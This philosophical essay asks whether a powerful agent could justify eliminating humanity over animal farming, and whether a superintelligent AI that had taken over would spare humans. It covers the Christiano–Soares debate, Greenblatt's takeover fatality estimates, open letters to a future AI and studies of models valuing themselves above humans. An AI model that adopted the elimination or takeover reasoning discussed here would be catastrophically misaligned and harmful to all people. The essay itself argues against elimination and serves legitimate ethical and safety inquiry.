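Philosophers disagree about what makes someone liable. On the strictest account, only a person who is to blame for a threat is liable. A second account also includes people who knowingly take a risk, such as a careful driver who blamelessly loses control of the car. The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson took the broadest view. In her example, the wind blows an innocent person down a well, and the fall will crush someone at the bottom. She thought the person at the bottom would be justified in killing the falling person in self-defence.

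A baby is not to blame for anything and has taken no risks. Thomson's account doesn't make the baby liable either, because the baby isn't about to harm anyone. A judge could say at most that the baby will probably grow up to buy meat, but killing the baby for that reason would mean killing someone for a choice they haven't yet made. The same reasoning applies to the world's more than 600 million children under five.

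Many adults are not liable either. *Moral Responsibility for Harming Animals* (2009) holds that third parties may use proportionate force against an attacker who is morally responsible and has no acceptable excuse, but a herder with no other source of food has a very good excuse.

The case of a shopper who buys a chicken every week is harder. Some philosophers think that a very small contribution to a wrong can't make a person liable to be killed, and they use this to argue that civilians aren't liable when their country fights an unjust war. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses a case that counts against this view. A man is drowning his victim in a bathtub, and 110 helpers each pour in a litre of water in the hope of a $20 reward. A hundred litres would be enough, so no single helper makes a difference. Still, if the victim could escape only by killing one of the helpers, killing one seems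 permissible.

The comparison with the shopper is uncomfortable because the shopper, like the helpers, adds a little to something terrible for a small benefit. But the helpers know they are taking part in a murder, while most shoppers grew up among decent people who regard buying chicken as normal. This gives the shoppers at least a partial excuse, although philosophers disagree about whether partial excuses reduce the force a defender may use. The bathtub case also depends on there being no other way out.

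A defender of elimination might concede that most people aren't liable and treat them like the person on the side track. People kill about 88 billion land animals for food each year. If each of those deaths counted for a hundredth of a human death, they would outweigh the killing of every living human within about ten years. People who give animals less weight will reject this calculation, but on some reasonable views, proportionality alone doesn't rule out elimination.

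*The Meat Eater Problem* (2022) makes a milder lesser-evil argument. It argues that if eating meat is wrong because animals suffer, this is in sharp tension with the belief that we must save strangers' lives, since those strangers may go on to eat meat. Many readers will take this as a reason to change what people eat, but would still save a drowning child. Even if the argument worked, it would not justify elimination, because killing people is harder to justify than failing to save them.

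### Remedies short of killing

Elimination most clearly fails the necessity condition. Someone who can stop an attacker by breaking his arm may not kill him, even if he is guilty. Ending factory farming would stop most of the harm to farmed animals and leave every human alive.

A supporter of elimination can reply that gentler methods are less reliable, and the odds do matter. If breaking the attacker's arm has only a 10% chance of saving the victim and killing him has a 90% chance, killing him may count as necessary. Campaigners have opposed cages for decades, but most laying hens are still kept in them, so a judge could reasonably expect another petition to achieve little.

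But a powerful judge has other options. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of knocking an attacker out harmlessly with an expert karate chop. A karate expert who could do this wouldn't need to use other force, though a victim who has never learned karate still might. An agent that could destroy humanity could very probably close the factory farms, or produce meat without animals so cheaply that the farms went out of business. So the power V4 gives the judge makes it much harder to argue that the judge has to kill.

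An agent could be able to destroy humanity but not govern it, just as a vandal can burn down a library without being able to run one. Such an agent would have a stronger case that elimination was necessary. But it would be much cruder than the judge people usually imagine, and it would still have to justify killing babies, who have done nothing wrong.

Defence also has to protect someone. Killing humans now can't help the animals they have already slaughtered, so killing for the sake of those animals would be punishment. Daily Philosophy reports that Todd May has suggested human extinction could be "a proper retribution". But punishment is only for the guilty, and a true verdict against humanity doesn't make every human guilty.

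### The benevolent world-exploder

None of these conditions matters in itself to a strict consequentialist, who thinks the right act is always the one with the best results. If the world would be better without humans, and the improvement would outweigh the harm of killing them, a strict consequentialist has to accept that killing them would be right.

A famous objection to one form of this theory responds to the philosopher Karl Popper, who suggested that people should aim for the least avoidable suffering instead of the greatest happiness. R. N. Smart (1958), in *Negative Utilitarianism*, imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone now alive will suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so using the weapon would reduce suffering. Negative utilitarians believe that only reducing suffering matters, so on their view the ruler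 has a duty to use it. Smart called this ruler a "benevolent world-exploder" and thought that using the weapon would plainly be wicked.

The ruler's reasoning doesn't depend on humans being harmful. It would apply equally to people who harmed neither each other nor animals and had only an occasional toothache. It also applies to animals, since they suffer too, and Smart ended by asking whether the ruler would be their saviour as well. A judge moved only by suffering would therefore want to end all sentient life, including the animals that the virus argument is supposed to protect. If it could remove only humans, and it believed that most wild animals have bad lives, it might leave humans in place.

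Popper had other principles, including "No tyranny", which destroying everyone would violate. Smart answered that a person who really put reducing suffering first would have to override these principles. The usual practical objection to a kindly tyrant is that tyranny leads to misery in the long run, but that wouldn't apply here because nobody would be left to suffer after the explosion.

Knutsson (2017) replies that traditional utilitarians, who add up happiness and subtract suffering, face at least as serious a problem. If someone could kill everybody and replace them with slightly happier beings, traditional utilitarianism would require it, even if the people killed were living in a paradise without suffering. He finds this worse than what negative utilitarianism implies, because a police officer may shoot someone who is about to murder a crowd, but nobody may shoot people to replace them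 with happier ones.

Johan Gustafsson accepts that many common objections to negative utilitarianism have counterparts against traditional utilitarianism, but he has proposed new objections that he thinks have no such counterparts. In its *Reply to Gustafsson’s “Against Negative Utilitarianism”*, the Center for Reducing Suffering argues that these do have counterparts, and that the counterparts are worse.

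Knutsson seems to be right that both theories have the problem, but this defends negative utilitarianism only against its rival. Someone who isn't committed to either theory can conclude that ethics involves more than adding up welfare. In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) tries to keep the concern with suffering without the duty to end all sentient life, by basing value on needs instead of pleasure and pain.

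Knutsson also gives practical reasons why killing all humans might not reduce suffering. Humans would no longer be there to help the wild animals that took over the land. Even if all sentient life on Earth ended, creatures that suffer could evolve again. If humans survived, they might one day relieve suffering elsewhere in the universe, although he accepts that they might spread it instead. These are good reasons for a negative utilitarian to hold back, but they depend on the facts, so they would not restrain a judge that had investigated and found that killing everyone would reduce suffering.

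### Crisp's asteroid

The Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp raised a less violent version of the question in 2021. In his version, a huge asteroid is about to wipe out all life on Earth, and you can deflect it. Crisp isn't sure you should, because of all the suffering that would follow if life continued, though most people think the answer is obviously yes. He borrows a test from the American philosopher C. I. Lewis, in which you imagine going through every painful and pleasant experience that will ever occur if there is no extinction. Crisp says he would refuse to go through them if offered the chance.

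Crisp also suggests that some agony may be so bad that no amount of happiness could make up for it. His example is an hour of torture by electric shock. Survivors often say that they cannot convey what it was like, and people who have been in great pain find it hard to remember properly, so the rest of us may well underestimate how bad it is. If he is right about such agony, it would be best to let the asteroid hit. He claims only that extinction might be good, and that philosophers should study the question much more.

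The Mises Institute's *Anti-life Ethics* objects that Crisp is judging the world from outside, like God regretting the creation of humankind, and that human beings shouldn't do this. Even if that is right about humans, it wouldn't persuade the imagined judge, because that judge really is outside.

A more serious problem is that Lewis's test puts everyone's experiences into a single life. Nobody has to live through all of them, and a person who would refuse to do so can still be glad of their own life. But keeping lives separate also supports Crisp's view, because a torture victim gets nothing from the happiness of strangers.

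Crisp asks about letting an asteroid hit Earth. People who agree with him can still think it wrong to kill everyone deliberately, since causing a death is usually harder to justify than allowing one. His asteroid would also kill the animals, so, like the world-exploder, it does not single out humanity.

### What a doubtful judge gains by waiting

Extinction is permanent, so a judge that is unsure of its verdict has another reason not to eliminate humans. Sparing them lets it change its mind later.

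A simple example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. In it, a world without humans is worth 0. The judge thinks there is a 60% chance that human existence is worth −100 and a 40% chance that it is worth +100. It can act now or wait until it learns which is true. Waiting involves a loss, c, which includes the harm that humans do in the meantime.

| Option | Expected value |
|---|---|
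| Eliminate humans now | 0 |
| Keep humans for ever | 0.6 × (−100) + 0.4 × 100 = −20 |
| Wait, learn the truth, then decide | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 − c = 40 − c |

If the judge had to choose between the first two options, it would eliminate humanity. But waiting is better than eliminating humans now whenever c is less than 40. If the news is bad, the judge can still eliminate them and has lost only c. If the news is good, it has avoided destroying something worth 100. If waiting loses 2 a year, the judge could investigate for almost 20 years and still do better than by eliminating humans now, and it could reduce that loss by closing the worst farms first.

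The result depends on several assumptions:

- The judge will learn the truth. If its finding has only an 80% chance of being right, whichever way the truth lies, waiting is worth 20 − c. At 60% or less, waiting gains nothing, because even good news would not give the judge a reason to keep humans.
- The judge will still be able to act. If there is a two-thirds chance that humans will become too strong to remove, the benefit of waiting disappears. An agent far more powerful than humans has little reason to fear this.
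- The judge has real doubts. If it thought there was only a 1% chance that human existence was good, waiting would be worth 1 − c. But to be that sure it would need to know how much a chicken's suffering counts and whether most wild lives are good, among other things.
- Killing has no cost of its own. If the killing itself counts as a loss, the case for waiting becomes stronger. If it counts as a loss of more than 20, even keeping humans for ever is better than eliminating them now.

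The example also assumes that the judge can measure everything on one scale and wants to maximize expected value. A judge that thinks killing innocent people is simply wrong would not need to calculate expected value to reject elimination.

*Arguments for Why Preventing Human Extinction is Wrong*, an online post that collects arguments for extinction, similarly proposes that people reduce their uncertainty before they change what they do. In the comments, one reader asks whether others would press a button that painlessly ended all life in the universe. That reader would not press it, out of humility, and would first consult as many philosophers as possible. Another points out that most people there who give priority to suffering don't favour bringing about human extinction.

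### How misanthropes live

People who think badly of humanity still have to decide how to live among humans. In his article for Daily Philosophy, Ian James Kidd describes four stances, two of which he takes from Kant. The Enemy of Mankind is violent, calls humans a cancer and talks of "unmaking civilization". The Fugitive from Mankind withdraws from ordinary society for good, which few people can do. The Activist tries to make large and lasting improvements, such as ending factory farming. The Quietist accepts that the world will stay much as it is and tries to live in it without becoming too involved in its wrongs.

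Only the Enemy would welcome the judge in the virus argument. Kidd treats those who call for extinction as extreme Activists, because they also want to transform human life, though by ending it. David E. Cooper, himself a thorough misanthrope, rejects both engineered extinction and a general refusal to have children as nihilistic.

Kidd finds more than one of these stances in Todd May. May urges people to organise and make human existence easier to justify, as an Activist would, but Kidd also finds some Quietism in the book. On Kidd's reading, May thinks humans should go extinct if they carry on as they are, but not if they learn to live more fairly and sustainably. Kidd calls holding several stances at once a "misanthropic predicament", because each is a whole way of living and nobody can fully follow them all. Two people with the same opinion of humankind may also respond to it differently,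 one by protesting outside a slaughterhouse every weekend and the other by staying at home to nurse injured hedgehogs.

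## Whether a more powerful agent would be kind to humans

An agent's beliefs about whether it has the right to eliminate humans don't settle whether it would do so. The kindness argument is a prediction, and it needs evidence about what powerful agents want, because reasoning alone doesn't make anyone kind. People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have debated this most closely. They ask whether a machine that had taken power from humans, and neither loved nor hated them, would let them live.

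### Christiano's case for a little kindness

Paul Christiano, an American AI researcher, made the best-known case for some hope in an online exchange in 2023. He gave "kindness" a narrow meaning. An agent is kind, in his sense, if it cares whether the weak creatures that happen to exist get what they themselves want. Someone who merely likes the look of cows in a field doesn't qualify, because a well-made model of a cow might please that person just as much. Christiano measured kindness by the share of its resources that an agent would spend in this way. He was interested only in tiny shares, enough for a trivial effort but not for a sacrifice. His argument runs roughly as follows:

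- Humans are slightly kind. They kill cows when it helps them, but not for arbitrarily small reasons, and together they would spend far more than a millionth of their resources on what weak creatures want.
- Humans are the only powerful minds that anyone has observed.
- A mind with many untidy preferences has many chances of including a kind one, and such a small preference costs too little for evolution or training to weed it out.
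- Conclusion: nobody should be nearly certain that a powerful AI would give humans less than a trillionth of its resources.

This conclusion is modest. Christiano also thought an AI takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions of people. He was objecting to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who he thought were about 90% sure that an AI's kindness would fall below a trillionth.

Perhaps humans make a mistake when they single out a trait because they have it themselves and then expect to find it in other minds. Christiano agreed that this would be a mistake with art, since humans ask about art only because they happen to like it. But any creature that built a powerful machine would want to know whether the machine was going to kill it, so humans would ask about kindness whether or not they were kind.

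Yudkowsky listed about ten accidents that helped make humans kind, such as their need to trade favours and their use of empathy to predict what others will do. He concluded that kindness is a fluke. Christiano drew the opposite conclusion, because if many separate causes each make a species a little kinder, other minds will probably have some of those causes or different ones of their own. For example, an AI learns to imitate people who are known to be kind, and its developers reward it for pleasing them.

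Christiano found only one opposing argument compelling. The argument is that evolution shaped humans while they were not very intelligent, and they then became intelligent too quickly for it to remove their kinder impulses. Developers keep training a machine as it becomes more intelligent, so they might remove such impulses unintentionally. Christiano replied that this would happen only if kindness was a handicap in training. It might well be a handicap for a system trained to win contests, but less so for one trained to help customers.

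### A millionth and a trillionth of world output

The world economy produces about $120 trillion of goods and services a year. A millionth of that is $120 million, and a trillionth is $120.

Humans easily pass the first threshold, Christiano's millionth of world output. The RSPCA, the main animal welfare charity in England and Wales, spends well over £100 million a year, which alone exceeds it. The Paulson Institute, The Nature Conservancy and Cornell University estimated that the world spent between $124 billion and $143 billion on protecting biodiversity in 2019, which was about 0.15% of world output, or 1,500 times the threshold.

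However, people can conserve a species without caring for its individual members. In 2024 the United States Fish and Wildlife Service adopted a plan that allows killing up to about 450,000 barred owls over 30 years, because barred owls are driving out the rarer spotted owl. A barred owl presumably wants to live as much as a spotted owl does. Much conservation spending also serves people, who want clean water, fish to catch and lions to photograph. An agent that conserved humanity in the same way might consider a few thousand healthy humans enough.

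By the same estimate, government subsidies that damage nature were two to four times the spending on conservation. So Christiano's first premise is probably true, but other preferences in the same mind can outweigh a kind preference, even one thousands of times stronger than his argument needs.

### What one kind mind proves

Christiano's second premise gives a sample of one, and people who agree about the sample can disagree enormously about what follows from it. Suppose that some fraction of all powerful minds are kind, and that nobody knows the fraction. A standard way to describe someone's opinion about it is a beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. The person's estimate that the next mind will be kind is

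a / (a + b)

Each kind mind they observe adds 1 to a, and each unkind mind adds 1 to b.

Two people could both start with an estimate of 1%, the first with a = 0.01 and b = 0.99, and the second with a = 1 and b = 99.

| | Before any evidence | After one kind mind | After one kind and one unkind mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.01/1 = 1% | 1.01/2 = about 50% | 1.01/3 = about 34% |
| Second person | 1/100 = 1% | 2/101 = about 2% | 2/102 = about 2% |

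The first person initially thought kindness was probably almost impossible. They gave about an 87% chance that fewer than one in a million minds are kind, and spread the rest thinly over all higher fractions. Seeing one kind mind almost rules out the tiny fractions and leaves their estimate spread nearly evenly from 0 to 100%. The second person was already confident that about one mind in a hundred is kind, so seeing one doesn't surprise them much.

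Human kindness is therefore strong evidence about other powerful agents only if it might have come from something that powerful minds generally share. Someone who attributes it to a run of luck in one family of apes will barely change their estimate of how likely such agents are to be kind. Christiano tries to move people from the second view towards the first with his remark about the ten accidents. The remark has some force, but it doesn't show how much machines and apes have in common.

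Humans may also be a biased sample of intelligent agents. Animals that couldn't cooperate would never have built cities or laboratories, so perhaps any species able to ask whether powerful agents are kind is unusually sociable. A machine doesn't need a society to raise it, so it may lack that sociability. But a machine that has learned from human writing isn't a random sample of possible minds either.

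### Caring in the wrong way

Soares, who later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, replied to Christiano. He granted that an AI might give people now alive a decent chance of an enjoyable future if it spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying their preferences in precisely the right way. But he thought most ways of satisfying someone's preferences would not be good for that person. If an AI granted every wish, for instance, only the most careful people would survive what they wished for. An AI trying to satisfy a baby's preferences would have to decide whether the baby should ever grow up.

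He doubted that even humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He might pay $5 to give all the fish in the world what they want, but he would rather spend it on helping them become creatures that understand friendship, which he values but the fish don't want.

Christiano answered that ordinary people don't behave like this. If someone hates their help, they try something else. He thought that a species that can talk could make it clear that it didn't want to be murdered, and that respecting this wish wouldn't require a deep theory of what the species really wants. Soares replied that he was worried about a less obvious problem, that a creature might agree to every step and still end up somewhere it would have rejected at the start, much as a teenager with unlimited power might commit permanently to a foolish philosophy.

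Christiano seems to be right about survival, because the wish not to be killed is among the easiest to discover and respect. Soares has a better case about whether humans would live well. He moved a little by the end of their exchange, saying that Christiano's argument made it more plausible to him that a hostile AI would keep humans around and warp them in some direction it preferred. He put the support for this at a threshold of at least 1 in 1,000.

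Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the subject in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the online supplement to their book. Their top guess is that an AI would not come to care about free people getting what they want merely because its training data contains the idea. If it did, they expect its other preferences to distort that concern. People who love nature might still change it if they could, so that insect larvae no longer ate their way through living flesh. Similarly, an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change them too. Or it might count every animal as a person and build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that outnumber all other animals.

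They offer these as illustrations, not forecasts. The example of the larvae is less gloomy than they suggest, because people want to get rid of flesh-eating larvae for the sake of the animals the larvae eat. Most animals that are harmed by other species would welcome that kind of change. But it would kill the larvae, and a kind agent that saw how humans treat chickens on farms might wonder whether humans are more like the larvae or the animals they eat.

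Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where they were arguing, raised a different doubt, that kindness to existing creatures might not survive long reflection. An agent might ask why it should favour the beings that happen to be alive over better ones it could create. Habryka compared this with the way people stopped making offerings to sky gods. They stopped because they came to think that "gods" was a poor description of anything real, not because they had become harsher. An agent might eventually think the same about "existing weak agents" and their "preferences".

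Christiano replied that this was a claim about what people would want if they thought for long enough, and that most people would not believe it. He didn't expect humans to eliminate 99% of their kindness to existing creatures. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, added that Habryka's view seemed to imply that humans, on reflection, would let humanity die out to free its resources for something else. Greenblatt found this implausible.

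G. A. Cohen carefully defended a bias towards valuable things that already exist, which is the preference Habryka expects to vanish. So a mind can reflect on that preference and keep it, though one philosopher's example can't show whether most minds would.

### What it would cost to spare humans

K2 is the claim that a powerful agent would have to give up very little to spare humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky estimates the amount in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He assumes that the agent surrounds the Sun with collectors to capture its energy. Leaving a gap to keep the Earth lit would mean giving up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of that energy. He compares this with asking the French billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 out of a fortune of $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but he won't send the money, because giving you $77 is not one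 of his goals.

Yudkowsky made the comparison to rebut people who think humans are safe simply because the solar system is big, and he is plainly right that size alone doesn't make humans safe. But it doesn't rebut Christiano, who expects the agent to care a little. Rich people often spend small shares of their wealth on things they like. Arnault's family and company, for example, pledged €200 million to rebuild Notre-Dame after the 2019 fire, about a thousandth of such a fortune. Yudkowsky himself says that Arnault could buy a $77 cookie if he wanted to, and that whether he does depends almost entirely on whether he wants to.

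How much a tiny share of resources could provide for humans depends on how they would live. The Sun emits about 380 trillion trillion watts, and a human body uses about 100.

| Share of the Sun's output | What it amounts to |
|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | About twice the sunlight that reaches the Earth |
| 4.5 in ten billion | The sunlight that reaches the Earth |
| 1 in a trillion | Nearly 20 times the energy humanity now uses |
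| 2 in a quadrillion | The energy that eight billion human bodies use |

An agent willing to use a billionth of its energy on humans could leave the Earth as it is. With only a trillionth, it could not leave the Earth its sunlight, but it could keep everyone alive indoors under lamps. Alexey Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, made a similar estimate for matter. He found that housing humanity in space stations, at ten tonnes per person, would take less than a hundred-billionth of the easily accessible solid material in the solar system.

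These figures make K2 look secure, but they leave out time and conflict. Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, thinks the main drawback of sparing humans would be delay, since an AI in a hurry to build would have to work around them. He expects the delay would probably be less than a month, and that the AI would lose well under a billionth of everything it could ever reach. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that an AI that had taken over would have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive, either because it wanted to or because someone else would reward it for doing so.

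Greenblatt also describes cases in which a slight motive to spare humans would not be enough. An impatient AI might not accept even a month's delay. Several AIs might be competing too fiercely for any of them to be considerate. An AI might also never get round to acting on the motive, and he points out that human organisations are very bad at carrying out tiny, easy aims unrelated to their main work. Or an AI might kill many people to win power, while humans could still stop it and sparing them was not yet easy. Overall, he estimates that a takeover would have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction and would kill about half of all people on average.

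John Clark Levin replied in 2026 that deaths on this middling scale are unlikely. He thinks people who saw the oceans starting to boil would fight back, which would give the AI a reason to kill the survivors. He compares takeovers to airliner accidents. Most of these kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because few crashes are just violent enough to kill some passengers and spare the rest. He puts the expected death toll of a takeover at about 89%. He also doubts that a rogue AI would calmly calculate the cost of sparing humans, since when today's systems misbehave, they often fall into something more like a delusion.

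Both sets of figures are informed guesses, and Levin and Greenblatt agree that the difference between the two sets should change few people's plans. Levin's point about resistance matters more for the kindness argument than his percentages do, because K2 assumes that humans are no threat, which becomes true only after they have lost.

Humans might also survive without freedom. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an online essay, treats it as likely that AIs with at least a slight concern for human welfare would let people live comfortably on a tiny share of the available resources but never let them control their own future again. K1 to K3 and their conclusion would all be true in that case, but many people who hope for kindness would be disappointed.

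### Chimpanzees, cattle and bees

According to A2, the part of the asymmetry objection that concerns evidence, if humans are unkind to weaker species, then intelligence and power are no reason to expect kindness. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith puts the worry this way: "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans."

Chimpanzees are the most hopeful case, because they are our closest living relatives and many people are fond of them. The online post *Are We Their Chimps?* predicts that a sufficiently capable AI would recognise humans as its forerunners, identify with them as humans somewhat identify with chimpanzees, and so want to preserve them. It cites the primatologist Jane Goodall as an example of a capable mind that came to care about chimpanzees.

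Readers replied that Goodall wasn't typical, even of clever people, since leading mathematicians don't regularly become conservationists. One added that most people would happily trade the welfare, numbers and freedom of chimpanzees for things they care about more. The decline of wild chimpanzees supports this claim. There may have been a million in 1900, and there are now at most about 300,000. Hardly anyone wanted this to happen, but hunters sold the meat, and loggers and farmers cleared the forest. People have been kinder when they had less to give up. The United States stopped invasive experiments on chimpanzees in 2015, and by then researchers had other ways to do most of the work.

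There are about 1.5 billion cattle, and they are in no danger of dying out, whereas their wild ancestor, the aurochs, went extinct in 1627. Farmers keep cattle because they are useful, and on that basis decide how the animals live, when they lose their calves and when they die. An agent that found a use for humans might also keep billions of them, which could be much worse for them than being left alone.

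Being useful to humans has not always kept bees safe, although their case seems more encouraging because humans need them as pollinators and beekeepers look after them. Until the 1980s, many beekeepers on the Canadian prairies killed their colonies every autumn. They bore the bees no ill will, but buying new ones from the United States in spring was cheaper than feeding the old ones through the winter. In 1987 Canada closed the border to American bees to keep out parasites. Because the bees were now difficult to replace, the beekeepers learned to keep their colonies alive through the winter.

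Humans have sometimes persecuted animals they hated, such as wolves, but they do most of their killing without hatred, because it serves some purpose. Their treatment of animals counts both for and against A2. Humans clear forests but also pay for sanctuaries, which gives some reason to expect kindness from intelligent beings, though only the slight kindness that Christiano describes. It gives no reason to expect that kindness to outweigh their other aims.

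The comparison becomes uncertain when we consider how much the agent would have at stake. Beef matters a good deal to the people who eat it, while the material in human bodies would be almost useless to an agent that could mine asteroids. That makes humans safer than cattle. But protecting every remaining chimpanzee would cost the rich countries almost nothing, and they still haven't done it. An agent that could easily save humans might likewise fail to do so because it was occupied with other things.

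### Minds that humans make

Carlsmith calls his argument "very far from airtight", partly because humans build the AI systems. Chimpanzees had no say in what humans would want, whereas AI companies try to give their systems particular values and can question those systems about the results.

In *Speciesism in AI* (2025), Monika Jotautaitė, Lucius Caviola and colleagues found that language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, were more likely than people to choose one human over several animals when asked whom to save. But the models didn't seem to favour humans simply for being human. They showed no preference between a human and an animal with equal mental capacities, and they tended to choose the animal when its capacities were greater. A system that consistently favoured greater mental capacities, and thought its own were the greatest, would put itself ahead of humans.

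Another experiment from 2025 hints at something like this. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues gave models long series of choices between two outcomes and inferred from the answers how much the models valued each one. The answers from GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, implied that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

A model's questionnaire answers may not match what it would do with real power, and a forced choice can create a preference where there was none. The models in these experiments are also older than those in use now. Most importantly, they learned from human writing, and companies then trained them to give answers that customers would accept. If they favour humans, that is evidence of what this training produces, not of what every rational agent must want. That evidence still weakens the comparison with chimpanzees, because humans can at least try to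 choose the values of the minds they build and check whether they succeeded.

### Giving the agent other reasons

An agent that doesn't care about humans might still spare them out of self-interest. In 2023 James Miller, Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander Miller wrote an open letter to a future superintelligence, hoping it would find the letter before it could destroy humanity. They assumed it would neither love nor hate humans, and appealed to its interests. Many of their arguments come from Turchin, who had estimated that such a message had about a 1% chance of making an unsafe AI safer.

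The letter tells the AI that keeping humans would take few resources and that it could always change its mind later. It also warns the AI that its world may be a simulation, whose makers may be testing it and may switch it off if it kills the people inside. If sparing humans takes a billionth of what the AI has, and killing them during a test would lose it everything, it seems the AI should spare them as long as it thinks the chance of a test is greater than one in a billion.

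Remote possibilities can also count against sparing humans. The simulators might be looking for an AI that isn't fooled by such stories, or they might reward whichever AI expands fastest. Turchin replies that these possibilities don't cancel out, because only killing humans is irreversible. This is a fair reply, but an AI that gave in to every remote threat could be manipulated by anyone with a good story. Turchin recognizes this danger and, to stop other people from exploiting it, tells the AI that he may himself be the messenger of the simulation's owners.

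The letter also suggests that the AI may one day meet powerful aliens, who would trust it more if it had treated its creators well. Greenblatt thinks aliens who cared about humans might pay an AI to keep people alive. Yudkowsky has mentioned a version in which the AI stores people and sells them to aliens a billion years later. All of these scenarios require aliens who care about humans in particular. Aliens who cared only about happiness might prefer the AI to fill the Earth with something happier than humans.

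Trade might give a powerful agent a stronger reason to be kind to humans. The letter argues that an AI which respected human property would find it easier to do business with other powerful agents. Economists have long known that even a country that is better at making everything can gain from trading with a less productive one. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania does. If each country makes its own, Freedonia needs 26 hours of labour and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps them for Sylvania's hot dogs, those figures fall to 25 and 45.

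This principle, called comparative advantage, shows that trading is better than leaving each other alone, but not that it is better than taking the other side's land. Yudkowsky points out that European settlers in America often gained more from taking the land than they could have gained by trading with its inhabitants. Trading with humans would be better for the AI than taking their sunlight only if they could produce more for it from that sunlight than it could produce alone, and he thinks it would be odd if they could.

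*Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, also from If Anyone Builds It, applies the same test to other uses. If an AI valued human advice because humans think differently from machines, it could instead design a variety of artificial minds that would differ from one another more than people do and use less energy. In chess, a human and a computer playing together now do worse than the computer alone. Being useful protects humans only if they are the best available means to something the AI wants, and it could probably make something better for nearly every purpose. An AI that still needed people to run its power stations would be an exception until it had robots to do the job.

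Kanad Chakrabarti revised the letter two years later and relied less on services that a machine could replace. Chakrabarti (2025) suggests that humans may be the only beings who create meaning as well as process information, and that the AI might enjoy showing off the Earth to visiting aliens as an ornament. Chakrabarti also asks for less in this version, accepting that AI may supersede humans in the end and requesting a delay of perhaps a few hundred years.

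Being interesting is a risky way to survive, however. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, warns that humans would probably suffer horribly under an AI that was fascinated by them or valued them as historical relics. A collector needs only a few specimens and prefers them not to change, so someone fascinated by beetles may kill a few and pin them in a drawer.

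Horses are a partial precedent for how a more powerful agent might treat humans it no longer needs. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915, when they pulled ploughs, carts and guns. By 1960 tractors and trucks had taken over the work, and only about 3 million were left. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares observes that horses are still around because some people like them. He thinks an AI would spare humans too if it liked having them around more than anything else it could make out of the same atoms.

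## Whether humans can ask for a kindness they do not show

Human cruelty to animals is some evidence of what a stronger agent might do, but people who raise the asymmetry objection often mean that humans would have no business objecting. This is A3, that those who refuse kindness to the weaker have no claim to kindness from the stronger. "No claim" can mean several things. On the standing version of the objection, humans lose the right to complain:

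- C1. Humans use weaker beings as they please and do not blame themselves for it.
- C2. Those who do a wrong without blaming themselves have no standing to blame others for the same wrong.
- Conclusion: humans have no standing to blame a stronger agent for using them as it pleases.

On the forfeiture version, they lose the protection itself:

- F1. Humans violate the rights of weaker beings.
- F2. Those who violate a right lose that right themselves.
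- Conclusion: humans have no right against similar treatment by a stronger agent.

On the principle version, they have already agreed to such treatment:

- P1. Humans act on the principle that superior beings may use inferior ones as they please.
- P2. Anyone who acts on a principle must accept it when it applies to them.
- P3. A much more intelligent and powerful agent would be superior to humans in the relevant sense.
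- Conclusion: humans must accept that such an agent may use them as it pleases.

### A hypocrite's complaint

In 2003 Israel's ambassador to Britain said on the radio that no grievance could justify deliberately targeting innocent civilians. In *Casting the First Stone* (2006), G. A. Cohen set aside whether the ambassador was right and asked whether he was in a position to condemn people who did so. Cohen described two ways to silence critics without denying what they say. One can reply that the critics have done the same thing, or that they share responsibility for the act. A powerful agent could answer human complaints by replying that humans have done the same to farmed chickens. If it were a machine that had learned its values from people, it could also reply that people share responsibility for what it does.

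Neither reply clears the agent of wrongdoing. Fritz and Miller, in *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame*, imagine two people, Jeff and Kate, who both cheat on the American law school entrance exam. When Jeff reproaches Kate, she asks who he is to blame her. She has a point, but she did cheat, and an honest candidate could tell her so. Similarly, if an agent wrongly killed humans, a lifelong vegan or another machine could say so.

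C1 doesn't cover everyone either. On Fritz and Miller's account, Jeff is a hypocrite if he is disposed to blame others for cheating but not himself, and has no good reason for the difference. Having cheated himself isn't enough to make him one. Someone who eats chicken and is ashamed of it would therefore keep their standing. So would someone with a good reason for treating humans and chickens differently, though the two sides disagree about whether there is such a reason.

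It is harder to explain why hypocrites lose their standing to blame at all. Macalester Bell points out that nobody thinks people lose the right to blame when they do it in petty or arrogant ways. R. Jay Wallace argues that everyone has an interest in avoiding moral criticism, and that hypocrites violate the equality of persons by protecting their own interest while ignoring other people's. Fritz and Miller add that this equality gives people the right to blame one another in the first place, so hypocrites reject the basis of their own right. Fritz and Miller (2021) also describe a rival account, on which the trouble with hypocrites is that they don't take seriously the norm they blame others for breaking.

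The equality account applies to the imagined agent even if chickens are not persons, because the unequal treatment is between the human critic and the agent. But the agent must be a person. If it can't act for moral reasons, blaming it makes no more sense than blaming a flood, whatever the critic has done.

Reis-Dennis (2025), in *Blame's Topography*, thinks the answer depends on which kind of blame we mean. He remembers a summer camp where the boys in his cabin chose a different boy to torment each year, so one of last year's bullies became the victim. Reis-Dennis thinks this boy can't be righteously indignant, because that would mean looking down on the others as if he were morally above them. But the boy can fittingly resent what they do to him, even though he have done the same to someone else, because resentment in this sense is a wish to get back on a level with people who have put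 themselves above him.

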